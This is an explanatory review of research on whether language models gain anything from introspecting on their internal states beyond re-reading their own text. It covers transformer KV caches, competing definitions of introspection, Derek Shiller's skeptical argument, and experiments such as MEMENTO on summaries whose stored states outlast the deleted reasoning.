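# Whether Language Models Benefit from Introspection Beyond Re-reading Their Own Output

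## How a language model stores and reuses its earlier processing

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. At each step it can use all the text so far, including the question, its unfinished answer and any working it has written down. The computer running it also stores many numbers produced while processing that text. Researchers who study introspection in language models ask whether a model can use those numbers to learn about itself. A narrower, more practical question is whether doing so helps the model. Suppose a model is halfway through a problem and its approach has failed. It could discover this from the text alone by rereading its draft. Access to its own processing might help it notice the failure sooner, change course or plan the rest of the solution, or it might add nothing beyond what rereading provides.

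Whether language models benefit from introspection beyond re-reading their own output depends partly on how they store and reuse earlier processing, which engineers know in detail, and partly on what counts as introspection, which researchers disagree about.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the network converts the latest token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and starts the next forward pass. All the numbers the network computes, at each token and each layer, make up its internal state. The running list at any one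 token is called the residual stream.

Almost all large language models are transformers, a design in which tokens exchange information through attention. At each layer, every token produces three vectors. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, a guide for developers, describes them as a query (what this token needs from its context), a key (what this token represents) and a value (the information it passes on if it turns out to be relevant). In the guide's example, "she sat by the river bank", the word "river" pushes the meaning of "bank" towards water and away from money. For a token at position p, the calculation is

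$$\alpha_{pj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{Q_p \cdot K_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{result}_p = \sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj} V_j$$

Here j runs over the current token and all earlier ones, d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer adds the result to the residual stream, then processes each token separately and passes the sum to the next layer.

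Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the state at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The keys and values of past tokens therefore never change, and the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, takes up 136 kilobytes per token and more than 100 megabytes after a conversation of twenty turns, while the words themselves take up a few bytes each.

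A small example shows who can read what. A model with 34 layers has to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, and has written three lines and most of a fourth:

3x − 6 = 2x + 5
3x − 2x = 5 + 6
x = 11
Check: 3(11 − 2) =

The next token ought to be 27. As the network processes that last equals sign, layer 20 reads the layer-20 keys and values of every earlier token, back to the start of the problem. Layer 20 made those from what layer 19 handed up, so anything that layers 1 to 19 worked out at the "11" on the third line is within reach. Something that layer 25 worked out at the "11" is out of reach until the processing of the equals sign has climbed to layer 26. Whatever layer 34 adds at the "11" stays out of reach for good, because no higher layer exists to read it. It can influence the future only through the token that the model writes next. (In Gemma itself, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a window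 of recent tokens, but four lines of algebra fit inside it.)

### Why re-reading rebuilds the store

The cache stores 136 kilobytes for every token, but Qasim and colleagues prove that it holds no information beyond what is in the text. A key or value is a fixed function of the residual stream at its token: the network rescales the stream, multiplies it by a matrix of frozen weights and, for keys, rotates the result by an amount that depends on position. The stream at each layer is a fixed function of the streams one layer down, and the streams at the bottom depend only on the tokens. A second run with the same weights over the same full text must therefore produce the same keys and values.

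Qasim and colleagues also checked this on six models of up to 4 billion parameters. They discarded the cache, recomputed everything, and had each model generate 30 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. Every token matched those generated with the cache. The experiment is modest, but the conclusion depends little on it because it follows from the definition of the architecture, and the proof applies to models of any size.

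Commercial services rely on the same fact. OpenAI saves the states of prompts that begin alike and charges as little as a twentieth of the normal rate for reusing them. According to its documentation, this does not change how the model generates its output. Saved states on its recent models last at least half an hour by default and may then expire. Someone who returns to a conversation the next morning may well be talking to a model that has rebuilt its entire state from the transcript, and could not tell this from the replies.

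On a busy server, however, rounding can make the rebuilt numbers differ from the originals in their last digits. Willison (2025), reporting an analysis by the company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changes in the number of requests the server handles together, which alter the results of the arithmetic. These differences come from other people's requests and carry no information about what the model was doing earlier.

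The states also determine the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely leave different states at their last token, where "almost surely" means that the exceptions need weight settings which ordinary training has zero probability of producing. Deliberate choices such as storing the numbers coarsely can still give two prompts the same state. Their algorithm recovers the exact text from the states at one layer. It tries candidates from the vocabulary for the first token until one reproduces the observed state, then does the same for each later token, using the tokens it has already recovered. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

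So the text and the states contain the same information, in the sense that either determines the other, but the states can be easier to use. The equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 determines that x is 11, but a reader still has to do the algebra. Similarly, a state may hold a result that the text only implies, and the model can use that result at later tokens without deriving it again. A fresh copy of the model has the same advantage, because it does the same computation at the same positions when it re-reads the text.

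### When the text and the states come apart

The proof holds only if the full text is available, the stored states have not been altered, and the weights are the same. To test whether stored states matter, researchers have to break one of these conditions.

Software often removes part of the context. When a long conversation outgrows the available space, services replace the older turns with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. OpenAI notes that one of its interfaces drops a model's hidden reasoning between turns. If the software deletes the stored states along with the text, the model continues from what remains. But if it deletes the old turns and keeps the states belonging to the summary, the cache may hold information that the visible text lacks. The model wrote that summary while attending to the whole conversation, so the keys and values at those words incorporate information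 from the deleted turns. A fresh copy of the model that read only the summary would compute different keys and values for the same words.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal states directly. In activation steering, they add a chosen direction to these states while the model runs, to change what it does. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found the direction for a concept such as cats by taking the states the model computes when asked to talk about cats and subtracting those it computes when asked to talk about anything. Adding this direction makes the model bring up cats unprompted. In their main experiment, they steered layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer model, and only while it built the cache for the first turn of a conversation whose wording they had fixed beforehand. They then switched the steering off and asked their question. The transcript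 was the same with and without steering, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cached states. Steering is called concept injection when the added direction stands for a known concept and the aim is to see whether the model notices.

Prefilling places text in the model's turn that the model did not generate. The text and the model's internal states still agree afterwards, because the network processes the inserted words like any others. However, the state just before an inserted word may have favoured a very different word, and that mismatch is available to the model when it processes later tokens. A fresh copy of the model reading the transcript would recompute the same mismatch.

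Finally, the equivalence fails when a different model, or the same model after further training, reads the text, because its different weights compute different states from the same words. Many tests of introspection rely on this difference to measure whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model does.

### The limit set by depth

Each layer reads only what lower layers have produced, which affects how a model can use its own conclusions. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with a 2025 conversation about Fred, who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash talked about a river bank. When next asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it said this was highly likely.

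Their explanation draws on an earlier study by Lepori and colleagues of another model, Gemma 2 9B. That study used a form of patching, which means copying an internal state from one run or place in the network into another to see what changes. In the shallow layers, the state at the word "bank" was a mixture of the two meanings, and only deeper layers settled on the river. When the model later processed the question about the cash machine, its shallow layers could read only the mixture, and they linked "bank" with money before deeper layers could read the settled meaning. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this mistake much less often. The limit on what shallow layers can read comes from the architecture, so better training can only work around it.

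The model can get around this limit by writing its conclusion down. A written token enters at the bottom of the stack, so every layer can use it. This is a large part of why models do better when they reason in writing. But writing takes extra computation, and it conveys only part of a rich internal state, which has to be expressed one token at a time. Mozer and colleagues call it a "cop out" for the kind of inference that people make without noticing, such as settling on the meaning of a word. In the algebra example, if the top layers at the "11" somehow registered that the solution looked wrong, the early layers at later tokens could act on that only if the model wrote something like "wait".

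Depth also limits how many times a model can revise a running result without writing, because each revision has to happen in a higher layer than the one before and the number of layers is fixed. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tested this with a task in which a model tracks the order of five objects through a long series of swaps. On sequences eight times as long as those in training, an ordinary eight-layer transformer got the final order right less than 1% of the time. A variant that feeds its upper layers' output back in at the next token reached 97%. Many tasks are easier than this one, because a network can often collapse a chain of updates into a few steps. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that for one broad class of patterns, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

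Within the depth limit, a result at one token can reach a point 20 layers higher and 50 tokens later by more than 10^16 possible routes. At each of the 20 layers, attention can carry the result forward by any number of tokens or leave it where it is, so the number of routes is the number of ways to split 50 steps among 20 layers, which is the binomial coefficient C(69, 19). Figures like this refute the claim that a transformer cannot in principle pass on anything about its earlier processing, but they don't show whether training has put any of these routes to use.

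### Using a state and representing it

In the algebra example, three different processes could help the model on its fourth line. The first is re-reading, in which the model attends to the written "x = 11" and substitutes the number, as anyone with the transcript could. The second is reuse of stored states. The network might have worked out 11 internally while it was still writing the second line, and later tokens might fetch that value from the cache. The value is a fact about the equation, not about the model. The third is self-monitoring, in which the model represents its own state, such as "I was unsure of the sign on line one", and uses that representation to guide what it does next.

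Re-reading and reuse overlap, since a fresh copy of the model that reads the transcript recomputes the stored 11 and can then retrieve it too. Reuse and self-monitoring are harder to tell apart in practice. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a step is correct, from the model's internal states. A successful probe shows that the internal states contain this information, but not that the model uses it, let alone represents it as a fact about itself.

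Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a task whose answer depends on a model's hidden states need not involve self-monitoring, because everything a language model does is computed from those states. Classifying the sentiment of a film review, for example, reads out a hidden state, and nobody considers that introspection. They compare self-monitoring to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on that description. Accurate reports cannot establish which kind of program produced them. A simple rule that prints a warning whenever the overall size of a state passes some threshold might detect tampering very reliably without any self-monitoring in this sense.

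This standard is too demanding for some purposes. Someone who only wants the model to recover from its mistakes has little reason to care whether it does so by reusing earlier processing or by monitoring itself. The distinction matters more to anyone who wants to trust what a model reports about itself.

### What counts as introspection

Most definitions of introspection depend on privileged access, which is knowledge of a model's states that an outside observer with the same text could not get as easily. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the human example of hunger, which a hungry person knows about in a way that onlookers do not.

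The most permissive definition drops this requirement. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) counts a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links the internal state to the report. Comșa and Shanahan reject a model's account of how it composed a poem about elephants, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. But they accept a Gemini model's report that its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, was low. The model inferred this correctly from the style of its own replies. The setting affected the report only through visible text, so under this definition re-reading one's own output can be introspection.

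Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this definition of introspection too broad. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report that he has a fever, but he has not introspected. They require introspection to use a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same computation or less. The temperature case fails that test. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence at many sampling temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the true value. A model also judged its own temperature no better than another model could. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with the weights and the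 transcript can rebuild every state the model had, but the model may be able to learn about those states with less computation.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker outsider for comparison. It defines introspection as correctly reporting a fact about oneself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not report. The researchers trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as what the third letter of their reply to a prompt would be, and then trained other models on the same records of behaviour. Their summary, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, reports that Llama 3 70B had a 17% advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behaviour. After fine-tuning, the effect appeared on simple tasks but not on harder ones. A commenter on the summary objected that the trained model may have learned to ignore the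 hypothetical and simply work out the third letter of the answer, which takes two steps of ordinary computation and no self-knowledge. The researchers replied that their definition excludes certain sources of knowledge but leaves the mechanism open, and that a model can learn something true about itself by simulating its own answer and reasoning about it. Singh and colleagues would grant such a model privileged access but still say that it represents none of its own states.

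Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, sets four conditions for a model's report on its own state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must stay internal and not pass through the model's earlier output, which excludes the temperature case. The report must also come from the model's representation of being in that state. Suppose a researcher stimulates whatever makes a model say "love", then asks what it is thinking about, and it says love. The stimulation may have produced the word directly, without any such representation. Lindsey admits that the experiments support this last condition only indirectly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since adopted all four conditions.

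Philosophers have objected to the loosest definitions of introspection. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that if introspection is any monitoring of internal states that helps to control behaviour, then it includes many systems that plainly do not introspect, because complex systems regulate themselves all the time. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* likewise asks which accurate self-representations should count as introspection. This is a good objection to the use of the word, but it matters less to the question of practical benefit, since self-regulation that rescues a failing solution is useful whatever we call it. However, a model that meets only the loosest definition may have done so by re-reading its own output, in which case its success is no evidence that access to internal states gave it any further benefit.

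## The argument that re-reading is enough

The philosopher Derek Shiller doubts that introspection would give a language model much that it could not get by reading its own draft. He made this case in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, soon after Lindsey first reported, in late 2025, that models can sometimes detect concepts researchers injected into their internal states. Nobody designed these models to introspect. If they can, it is most likely because introspection helped with something their training rewarded, so Shiller goes through the stages of training and asks what introspection could have helped with.

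### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. People wrote most of this text and other language models wrote some of it, so the model's own activations seem a poor guide to what comes next. People can sometimes predict each other by looking inward, because their minds work alike. Shiller expects a language model's internals to differ considerably from those of the people it imitates, so that a good model of people would be more useful to it than a good model of itself. He allows that a network might learn to imitate people by becoming like them, and might learn to introspect as part of this, but he considers the idea very speculative. Becoming like people would also help more with predicting dialogue than with predicting code or scientific papers.

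Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, had already proposed two ways ordinary training might reward something like introspection. First, language models can give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that the continuations they rate at 70% turn up about 70% of the time, and this may involve assessing how strong their internal evidence is. Second, they learn from text that similar systems wrote, such as ChatGPT conversations posted online, and could predict it by working out what they themselves would say. Shiller's objection doesn't apply to the second proposal, since a model does resemble its predecessors. But neither proposal requires self-monitoring. A model can find out what it would say next just by computing the next token, as it always does. Ordinary processing also produces the 70% probability, and the network doesn't have to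 represent the fact "I am 70% sure" to do so.

After pretraining, developers collect several replies to the same request and shift the model towards the ones people prefer. This training rewards knowing what users like. Shiller grants that a sense of its own uncertainty could help a model avoid false statements, but he thinks that assessing uncertainty doesn't require anything as elaborate as introspection.

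Training on checkable answers looks more promising. Developers give the model problems in mathematics or programming, let it write out its reasoning, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model is now working with its own text, and Shiller accepts that understanding its own progress might help it know when to change course or how best to continue. But he finds it hard to explain what introspection would add to reviewing the draft in the standard way. A model can judge that a stranger's approach is fruitless without access to the stranger's mind, so it is unclear why it would need access to its own states to judge its own reasoning.

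He also thinks this stage is unlikely to create a robust new ability, because it mostly improves things a model can already do moderately well. He adds that introspection might help a learner draw general lessons from many episodes of reasoning, but a language model trains on each problem separately and has no lasting memory.

The doubt about memory is the weaker of the two. A model retains no memory of each problem, but training changes its weights, and those changes accumulate over many problems. If some pattern of activations tended to precede failed solutions, training could in principle teach the model to respond to it. Some evidence suggests that models learn little about themselves this way. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked current models to estimate their own capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, from a lower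 tier, gave themselves similar scores on an index of general capability. Even when they could write code and search the web to test themselves, the models barely revised their estimates. These were quick experiments, though, and a model could lack an accurate estimate of its general ability and still detect that its current solution is going wrong.

The doubt about new abilities has more support. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without special training for long reasoning could correct errors that researchers had planted in their working. It concluded that reasoning training amplifies traits already present. This fits Shiller's picture of the last stage, but it also means that models could already notice some errors before that training. Since they can do this with errors they did not make, re-reading may be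 enough.

An ability can also appear without anyone rewarding it directly. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) notes that AI systems now outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, although nobody had to build self-reference into the networks or their training. That counts against the idea that high intelligence needs a special mechanism for self-reference. But Aaronson adds that models can talk about themselves as a by-product.

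*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a small example of such a by-product. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, and found that it could answer even though it had not been trained on that task. But they restricted its answers to the 50 words used in training, so a model that had only learned to produce a certain word after a certain question would also pass.

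### Judging a stranger's work

Shiller's argument depends mostly on the comparison with a stranger. The comparison shows that a model can judge reasoning without access to the states behind it, but such access might still improve the judgement. If it does, a model should have some advantage over other models in judging its own work.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found little sign that models have an advantage in predicting whether their own answers are correct. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. In another comparison, a Qwen model and a Llama model were about equally good at predicting whether Qwen's answers were correct, and also whether Llama's were. If the models had a private signal of confidence, each should have predicted its own correctness better than the other model did. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment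 in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states, which seemed to show that the models could read those states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels just as well.

The same pattern appears when models predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their actual behaviour in various evaluations. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better predictor of a given model's behaviour (+0.35) than that model's own predictions (+0.24). Averaging does favour the group, because individual errors partly cancel out, but the result would still be surprising if models had much private knowledge of their own behaviour.

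*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence against this argument. It measured how much a model's explanation of an answer helps to predict the model's behaviour elsewhere, then swapped in explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the others came from a stronger model. Part of this advantage may come from a model having seen its own reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering. But the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which write no such trace.

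Shiller suggests that results of this kind may arise because one cause produces both the behaviour and the description. A model asked whether it would agree that Lincoln was the 14th president can work out whether he was, much as it could work out the third letter of its own reply. Researchers have also trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-takers, although the training never described them that way. If a model represents the assistant character it plays as someone who likes risk, that representation could produce both the choices and the description.

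Comparisons between models cannot settle whether a model benefits from access to its own internal states, because models also differ in knowledge and skill. Even if a stronger model judges a weaker model's answers as well as the weaker model does, the weaker model may still have benefited from that access. A model may also explain itself better than other models can because the same habits shape both its answers and its explanations.

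### Useful abilities that stay narrow

Shiller accepts that stored states can be useful, and his doubts are about self-monitoring. He argues that because computation is limited, a well-trained model should often retrieve the expectations it has already formed about coming text instead of working them out again at every token. He calls this "efficient reutilization".

Shiller also finds it plausible that models detect anomalies. Lindsey had suggested that a model may have a mechanism that responds when its activations differ from what would be expected in that context. Shiller thinks it would be more surprising if models could not recognise odd combinations of concepts, since these may deserve closer attention. But a model needs several more steps to get from an unusual activation to a representation of that activation that it can reason about. The anomaly could just as well be in the model's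 representation of whoever is writing the text. Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of their input, which fits a general anomaly detector better than a sense of their own states.

None of this would amount to a general ability to introspect. Shiller compares it to early animals that needed only to tell day from night. They could have evolved light-sensitive cells for this, but that gives no reason to expect colour vision. A transformer has many small units called attention heads, each of which extracts particular information from earlier tokens. Training on one introspective task may produce heads that extract only what that task needs. For instance, developers could occasionally copy a model's internal state at one token onto the next and train the model to count the copies. Shiller is confident that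 the model would learn this, but sees no reason why it would then be good at any other introspective task.

A simple test shows how patchy models' access to their own processing can be. In 2024, Laine and colleagues asked models how many tokens were in strings of 3 to 20 tokens, and the best, GPT-4, was right 12% of the time. Shiller once thought this result damning, because the number of processing steps is among the most basic things a model could know about itself. He now thinks the task is harder than it looks, because attention returns a weighted average, which makes counting awkward, and because models have good reason to attend to whole words and ignore the fragments that make them up.

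This is a good reason not to infer a general ability to introspect from success on one test, but a mechanism that detected only that the current approach was failing could still be useful.

### Replies to the argument

A commenter on Shiller's essay discusses reasoning models that have practised noticing when they are confused and should start again. The commenter leaves open whether such a model becomes better at introspecting or only better at judging whether a person would be confused in the same situation. However, a model's own draft differs from someone else's because the states the model computed while writing helped to choose each word. Those states may hold information that the words leave out, for example that a plus sign was only slightly more probable than a minus sign. A different model reading the draft could not easily recover this information, though a fresh copy of the same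 model could.

Storing a judgement also lets the model act on it at later tokens without using more layers to form it again. Shiller already grants that stored results are useful, so this doesn't rebut his argument. Using the stored judgement may even count as introspection under the definition that Song and colleagues propose, because an outsider would need more computation to rebuild it. However, the model could still use the judgement without representing it as its own.

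Another reply is that models might learn to introspect by imitating people who do. The internet contains many descriptions of people introspecting, and pretraining rewards models for predicting them. The same commenter calls this "training in acting". Accurate introspection might be the easiest way for a model to predict these descriptions if its processing were close enough to human thought. Otherwise, reporting its real processing would make its predictions worse, and training would teach it not to report what it found.

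The commenter also suggests that introspection is useful to humans because it makes skills easier to teach. A toolmaker who can explain why she struck the flint higher up this time teaches more than one who can only demonstrate. Shiller replied that he still found the evolution of introspection mysterious, because bad introspection does not seem useful. The commenter answered that even a vague explanation helps the learner a little. But Shiller's challenge was to explain how introspection helps whoever is solving the problem, and here the benefit goes to the learner.

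Philosophers have made broader cases for introspection. Perez and Long quote David Chalmers, who expects any intelligent system to have a model of its own cognitive states. For example, a system that judges it is in danger would benefit from representing that it has made this judgment. In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) respond to the objection that training data offers no direct route to self-knowledge, and argue that language models may even introspect better than people. Chalmers gives a reason to expect a benefit, but his argument doesn't answer Shiller's question of how the extra representation would improve the next step of a solution.

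No one has established which kind of training would produce the ability to introspect. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports 400 failed attempts to reproduce Lindsey's result on a large open model, and leaves the question about training open. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) does not assume that current training is likely to lead to introspection, which is partly why he favours other explanations of a year of "fairly messy" results.

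### What a convincing answer would need

Shiller asks what a model gains from introspection beyond re-reading its own text, so an experiment that answers him has to compare two runs with the same tokens in the same order. If only one run includes the words "wait, this looks wrong", ordinary reading could explain any difference in what follows.

The runs must also differ in their access to internal states. If the model's working has been deleted but its summary kept, researchers can remove the working's effect on the summary's internal states. They can also alter the states by steering. Deleting only the KV cache does not create a difference, because the model would rebuild it from the text.

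Finally, the difference in access has to change how well the model does at a task. It might solve more problems, or solve the same number with less computation. Accurate reports about internal states are not enough. Measuring success also avoids another of Shiller's worries, that a model able to introspect might never say so. Most first-person text in its training came from somebody else, so training does little to teach the model that "I" means itself. If introspection improved its solutions, its score would rise even if it never reported introspecting.

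Suppose a model solves 70% of problems with its states intact and 60% after researchers replace them. The replacement may simply have damaged its processing, so the researchers also need to try an irrelevant change of the same size. If that does no harm, the original states were helping, but they may have done so by storing a result. To show self-monitoring, Singh and colleagues require a case in which self-monitoring and ordinary processing predict different behaviour. In the algebra example, the model would go back to check line one whether it believed "line one is probably wrong", which is about the equation, or "I was unsure at line one", which is about itself. The predictions differ when the model hesitated over a line that is plainly correct on the page, because then only the belief about itself gives it a reason to go back.

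## The same summary text with and without its stored states

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers published *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment close to the one Shiller's argument calls for. They trained language models to reason in blocks, summarise each block and continue from the summaries. They wanted to save memory, because a model working on a hard problem can write tens of thousands of tokens, but the method also produces summaries whose stored states were computed while the model could still see the working. The researchers replaced those states with new ones, left the words unchanged, and measured how much worse the model did.

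### How the models learned to reason from summaries

The training data came from 228,000 reasoning traces by another model, QwQ-32B, on problems in mathematics, science and programming. A language model rated how suitable each gap between sentences was as a stopping place, and an algorithm used the ratings to cut each trace into blocks of similar length. A language model then compressed each block into a summary, called a memento, which had to keep every formula, intermediate value and rejected approach that later steps might need. A separate check scored each memento out of ten and listed what was missing. The share scoring at least eight rose from 28% at the first attempt to 92% after revision. The average block has about 1,150 tokens and the average memento 194, so about 10,900 tokens of reasoning shrink to 1,850.

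Training had two stages, each using 31,000 of these traces. In the first, the models learned to write blocks and mementos with all the text visible. In the second, the software hid each block from every later token once its memento was complete. When a trained model runs, the software deletes the block's keys and values from the cache and keeps the memento's. Suppose a block contained the algebra from the earlier example and its memento was just "x = 11". Later tokens could not attend to the algebra, but they could attend to the keys and values at "11", which the network computed while the algebra was still visible.

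The models lose some accuracy by working this way. On the 2026 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, Qwen3-8B got 57.3% of its attempts right, against 64.7% for a version fine-tuned on the original traces without mementos. With mementos, the cache peaked at 1.0 gigabytes, down from 2.6. Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy back to 64.9%, with a somewhat larger cache.

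### Recomputing the states

Kontonis and colleagues ran the same trained Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 in two ways. In normal operation, each memento keeps the states that the network computed while the block was visible. In the restart condition, the model still writes each memento with the block in view, but the software then discards the whole cache and runs the network again over the problem and the mementos so far, without the blocks. The mementos' text stays the same, but their states are no longer computed with the blocks in view. Accuracy was 66.1% in normal operation and 50.8% in the restart condition.

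Chance probably doesn't explain the drop. The researchers made 64 attempts at each problem in normal operation but only 8 in the restart condition. Across the 30 problems, that still gives 240 restart attempts, enough to put the lower figure within about 3 points of its true value most of the time. But the test covered only one model and one set of problems, so the drop could be quite different with others.

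The text is the same only at each handover. Once the model starts its next block, the two runs can diverge and produce different mementos. The comparison is still valid because, apart from the random choice of tokens, only the states can make the runs differ. But small losses can add up. Mathematical traces in the training data typically have nine blocks, and so eight handovers. Losing about 3% of the remaining successes at each handover would produce the whole drop.

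### What the states retain

To find out what the retained states contain, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real reasoning traces. They then trained a probe to read the digits from the keys and values at the mementos, whose words had nothing to do with the passcode.

| Where the probe looked | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Second memento, written with the passcode in view | 65.2% | 71.2% |
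| Third memento, written after its removal | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

At the first memento, which comes before the passcode, the probe did no better than guessing. The third memento could never attend to the passcode, so any information it held about the passcode must have come through the second memento's states. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe found almost nothing at the third memento's fourth layer (10.8%) but reached 26.5% at its last layer. This fits the depth limit, because the information had to pass to a later token twice.

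A tiny four-layer transformer showed the same pattern. During training, its accuracy at its own task rose from 77% to 95%, while the share of digits that a probe could recover after the block's removal stayed between 17% and 19%. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the leak comes from the architecture rather than training. That seems right for the passcode, which doesn't help solve the problem. For the same reason, though, probing for the passcode didn't identify what helped the model on AIME.

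Other experiments show that models can also use such remnants. *AbridgeKV* (2026) planted a four-digit value in a model's mathematical working and then compressed the working into the states of a few special tokens. When prompted for the value later, the model favoured the right four digits in 73% of cases, compared with 98% with the full cache. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports an accidental case. It stored the states of a passage that had followed a user's name and reused them in a new prompt. The model could sometimes produce the name, although the passage did not contain it.

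### Lost information or unfamiliar states

The restart may have hurt the model because the new states lacked useful information, or because they were unfamiliar. In the second stage of training, the model had continued only from mementos whose states the network computed while it could attend to the block. It might do worse with any other kind of state, even if the original states held nothing useful. The experiment has no control for this, such as recomputing the mementos after an irrelevant block.

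Models without this training help separate the two explanations. They are trained with states computed from the visible text, so unfamiliarity should put retained states at a disadvantage. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) gave a model worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' states and kept the question's. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% when the model had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it could still attend to them. The question's states kept about four fifths of the examples' benefit, even though the question's wording was the same in all three conditions.

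*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tested five untrained models with a cache that held only the latest 512 tokens. Each prompt introduced a secret code with a phrase such as "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:", continued with filler, and asked for the code at the end. In one condition, the code was still among the last 512 tokens but the phrase that defined it was not. With retained states, the models picked the right code from four candidates 95.8% of the time on average. With states recomputed from the same 512 tokens, they were right 40.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models had access to the code's text in both cases, but only the retained states could carry the earlier information that it was the secret.

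Results varied much more once the models could no longer access the code itself. With the shorter phrase "The secret code is:", accuracy just after this point ranged from 32% for the smallest model to 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Meta's Muse Glimmer. The last two have layers that attend only to recent tokens, so they may have learned in training to pass information along. But the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

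So retained states can carry useful information that the remaining words lack, even in a model that was never trained to rely on them. But these tests were designed to make the missing information essential. A model trained to reason without retained states might learn to write down whatever it needs.

Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of whether stored states help beyond the text itself, in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small models to play text games and repair software, deleting part of the context whenever it grew too long. Some models kept the stored states of the remaining text and others recomputed them. In the games, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate under most deletion rules when both used the same rule. On a benchmark of 500 software repairs, a model with retained states scored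 52.7% and one with recomputed states scored 53.4%, but these two models used different deletion rules.

The similar scores don't mean that the models were unable to use retained states. In a separate experiment, Penaloza and colleagues assigned a model a fruit, had it write numbers, and then deleted the assignment. After reinforcement learning, the model could pick its fruit from a list every time if it had written enough numbers while the assignment was visible. With only 16 or 32 tokens of numbers, it was unreliable. The numbers didn't reveal the fruit, so the answer had to come from the states stored for them.

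These results suggest that unfamiliarity accounts for some of MEMENTO's 15-point drop. To find out how much, researchers would have to train a second Qwen3-8B on the same traces with recomputed states from the start.

### Restoring the block

If the software restored the deleted block and applied the same masking, the network would recompute the same states and the gap would disappear. MEMENTO therefore shows an advantage for stored states over reading the summary alone, but none over re-reading the whole draft. DeLise and Cromelin found the same in practice, as their models were nearly perfect when they could attend to the full prompt.

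A model may do better with the blocks visible than with only their traces in the mementos. Kontonis and colleagues taught an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write mementos with every block visible, and it scored 44.7% on AIME 2024. After the second stage of training, with the blocks hidden, it scored 32.7%. The extra training may account for part of that difference.

Stored states make the model more efficient, because it keeps the states of 1,850 tokens instead of 10,900 and doesn't have to process the rest again. This matters for Shiller's argument because he compares introspection with reviewing a draft that is still available. When the draft is gone or too long to process again, stored states can improve the next step of a solution.

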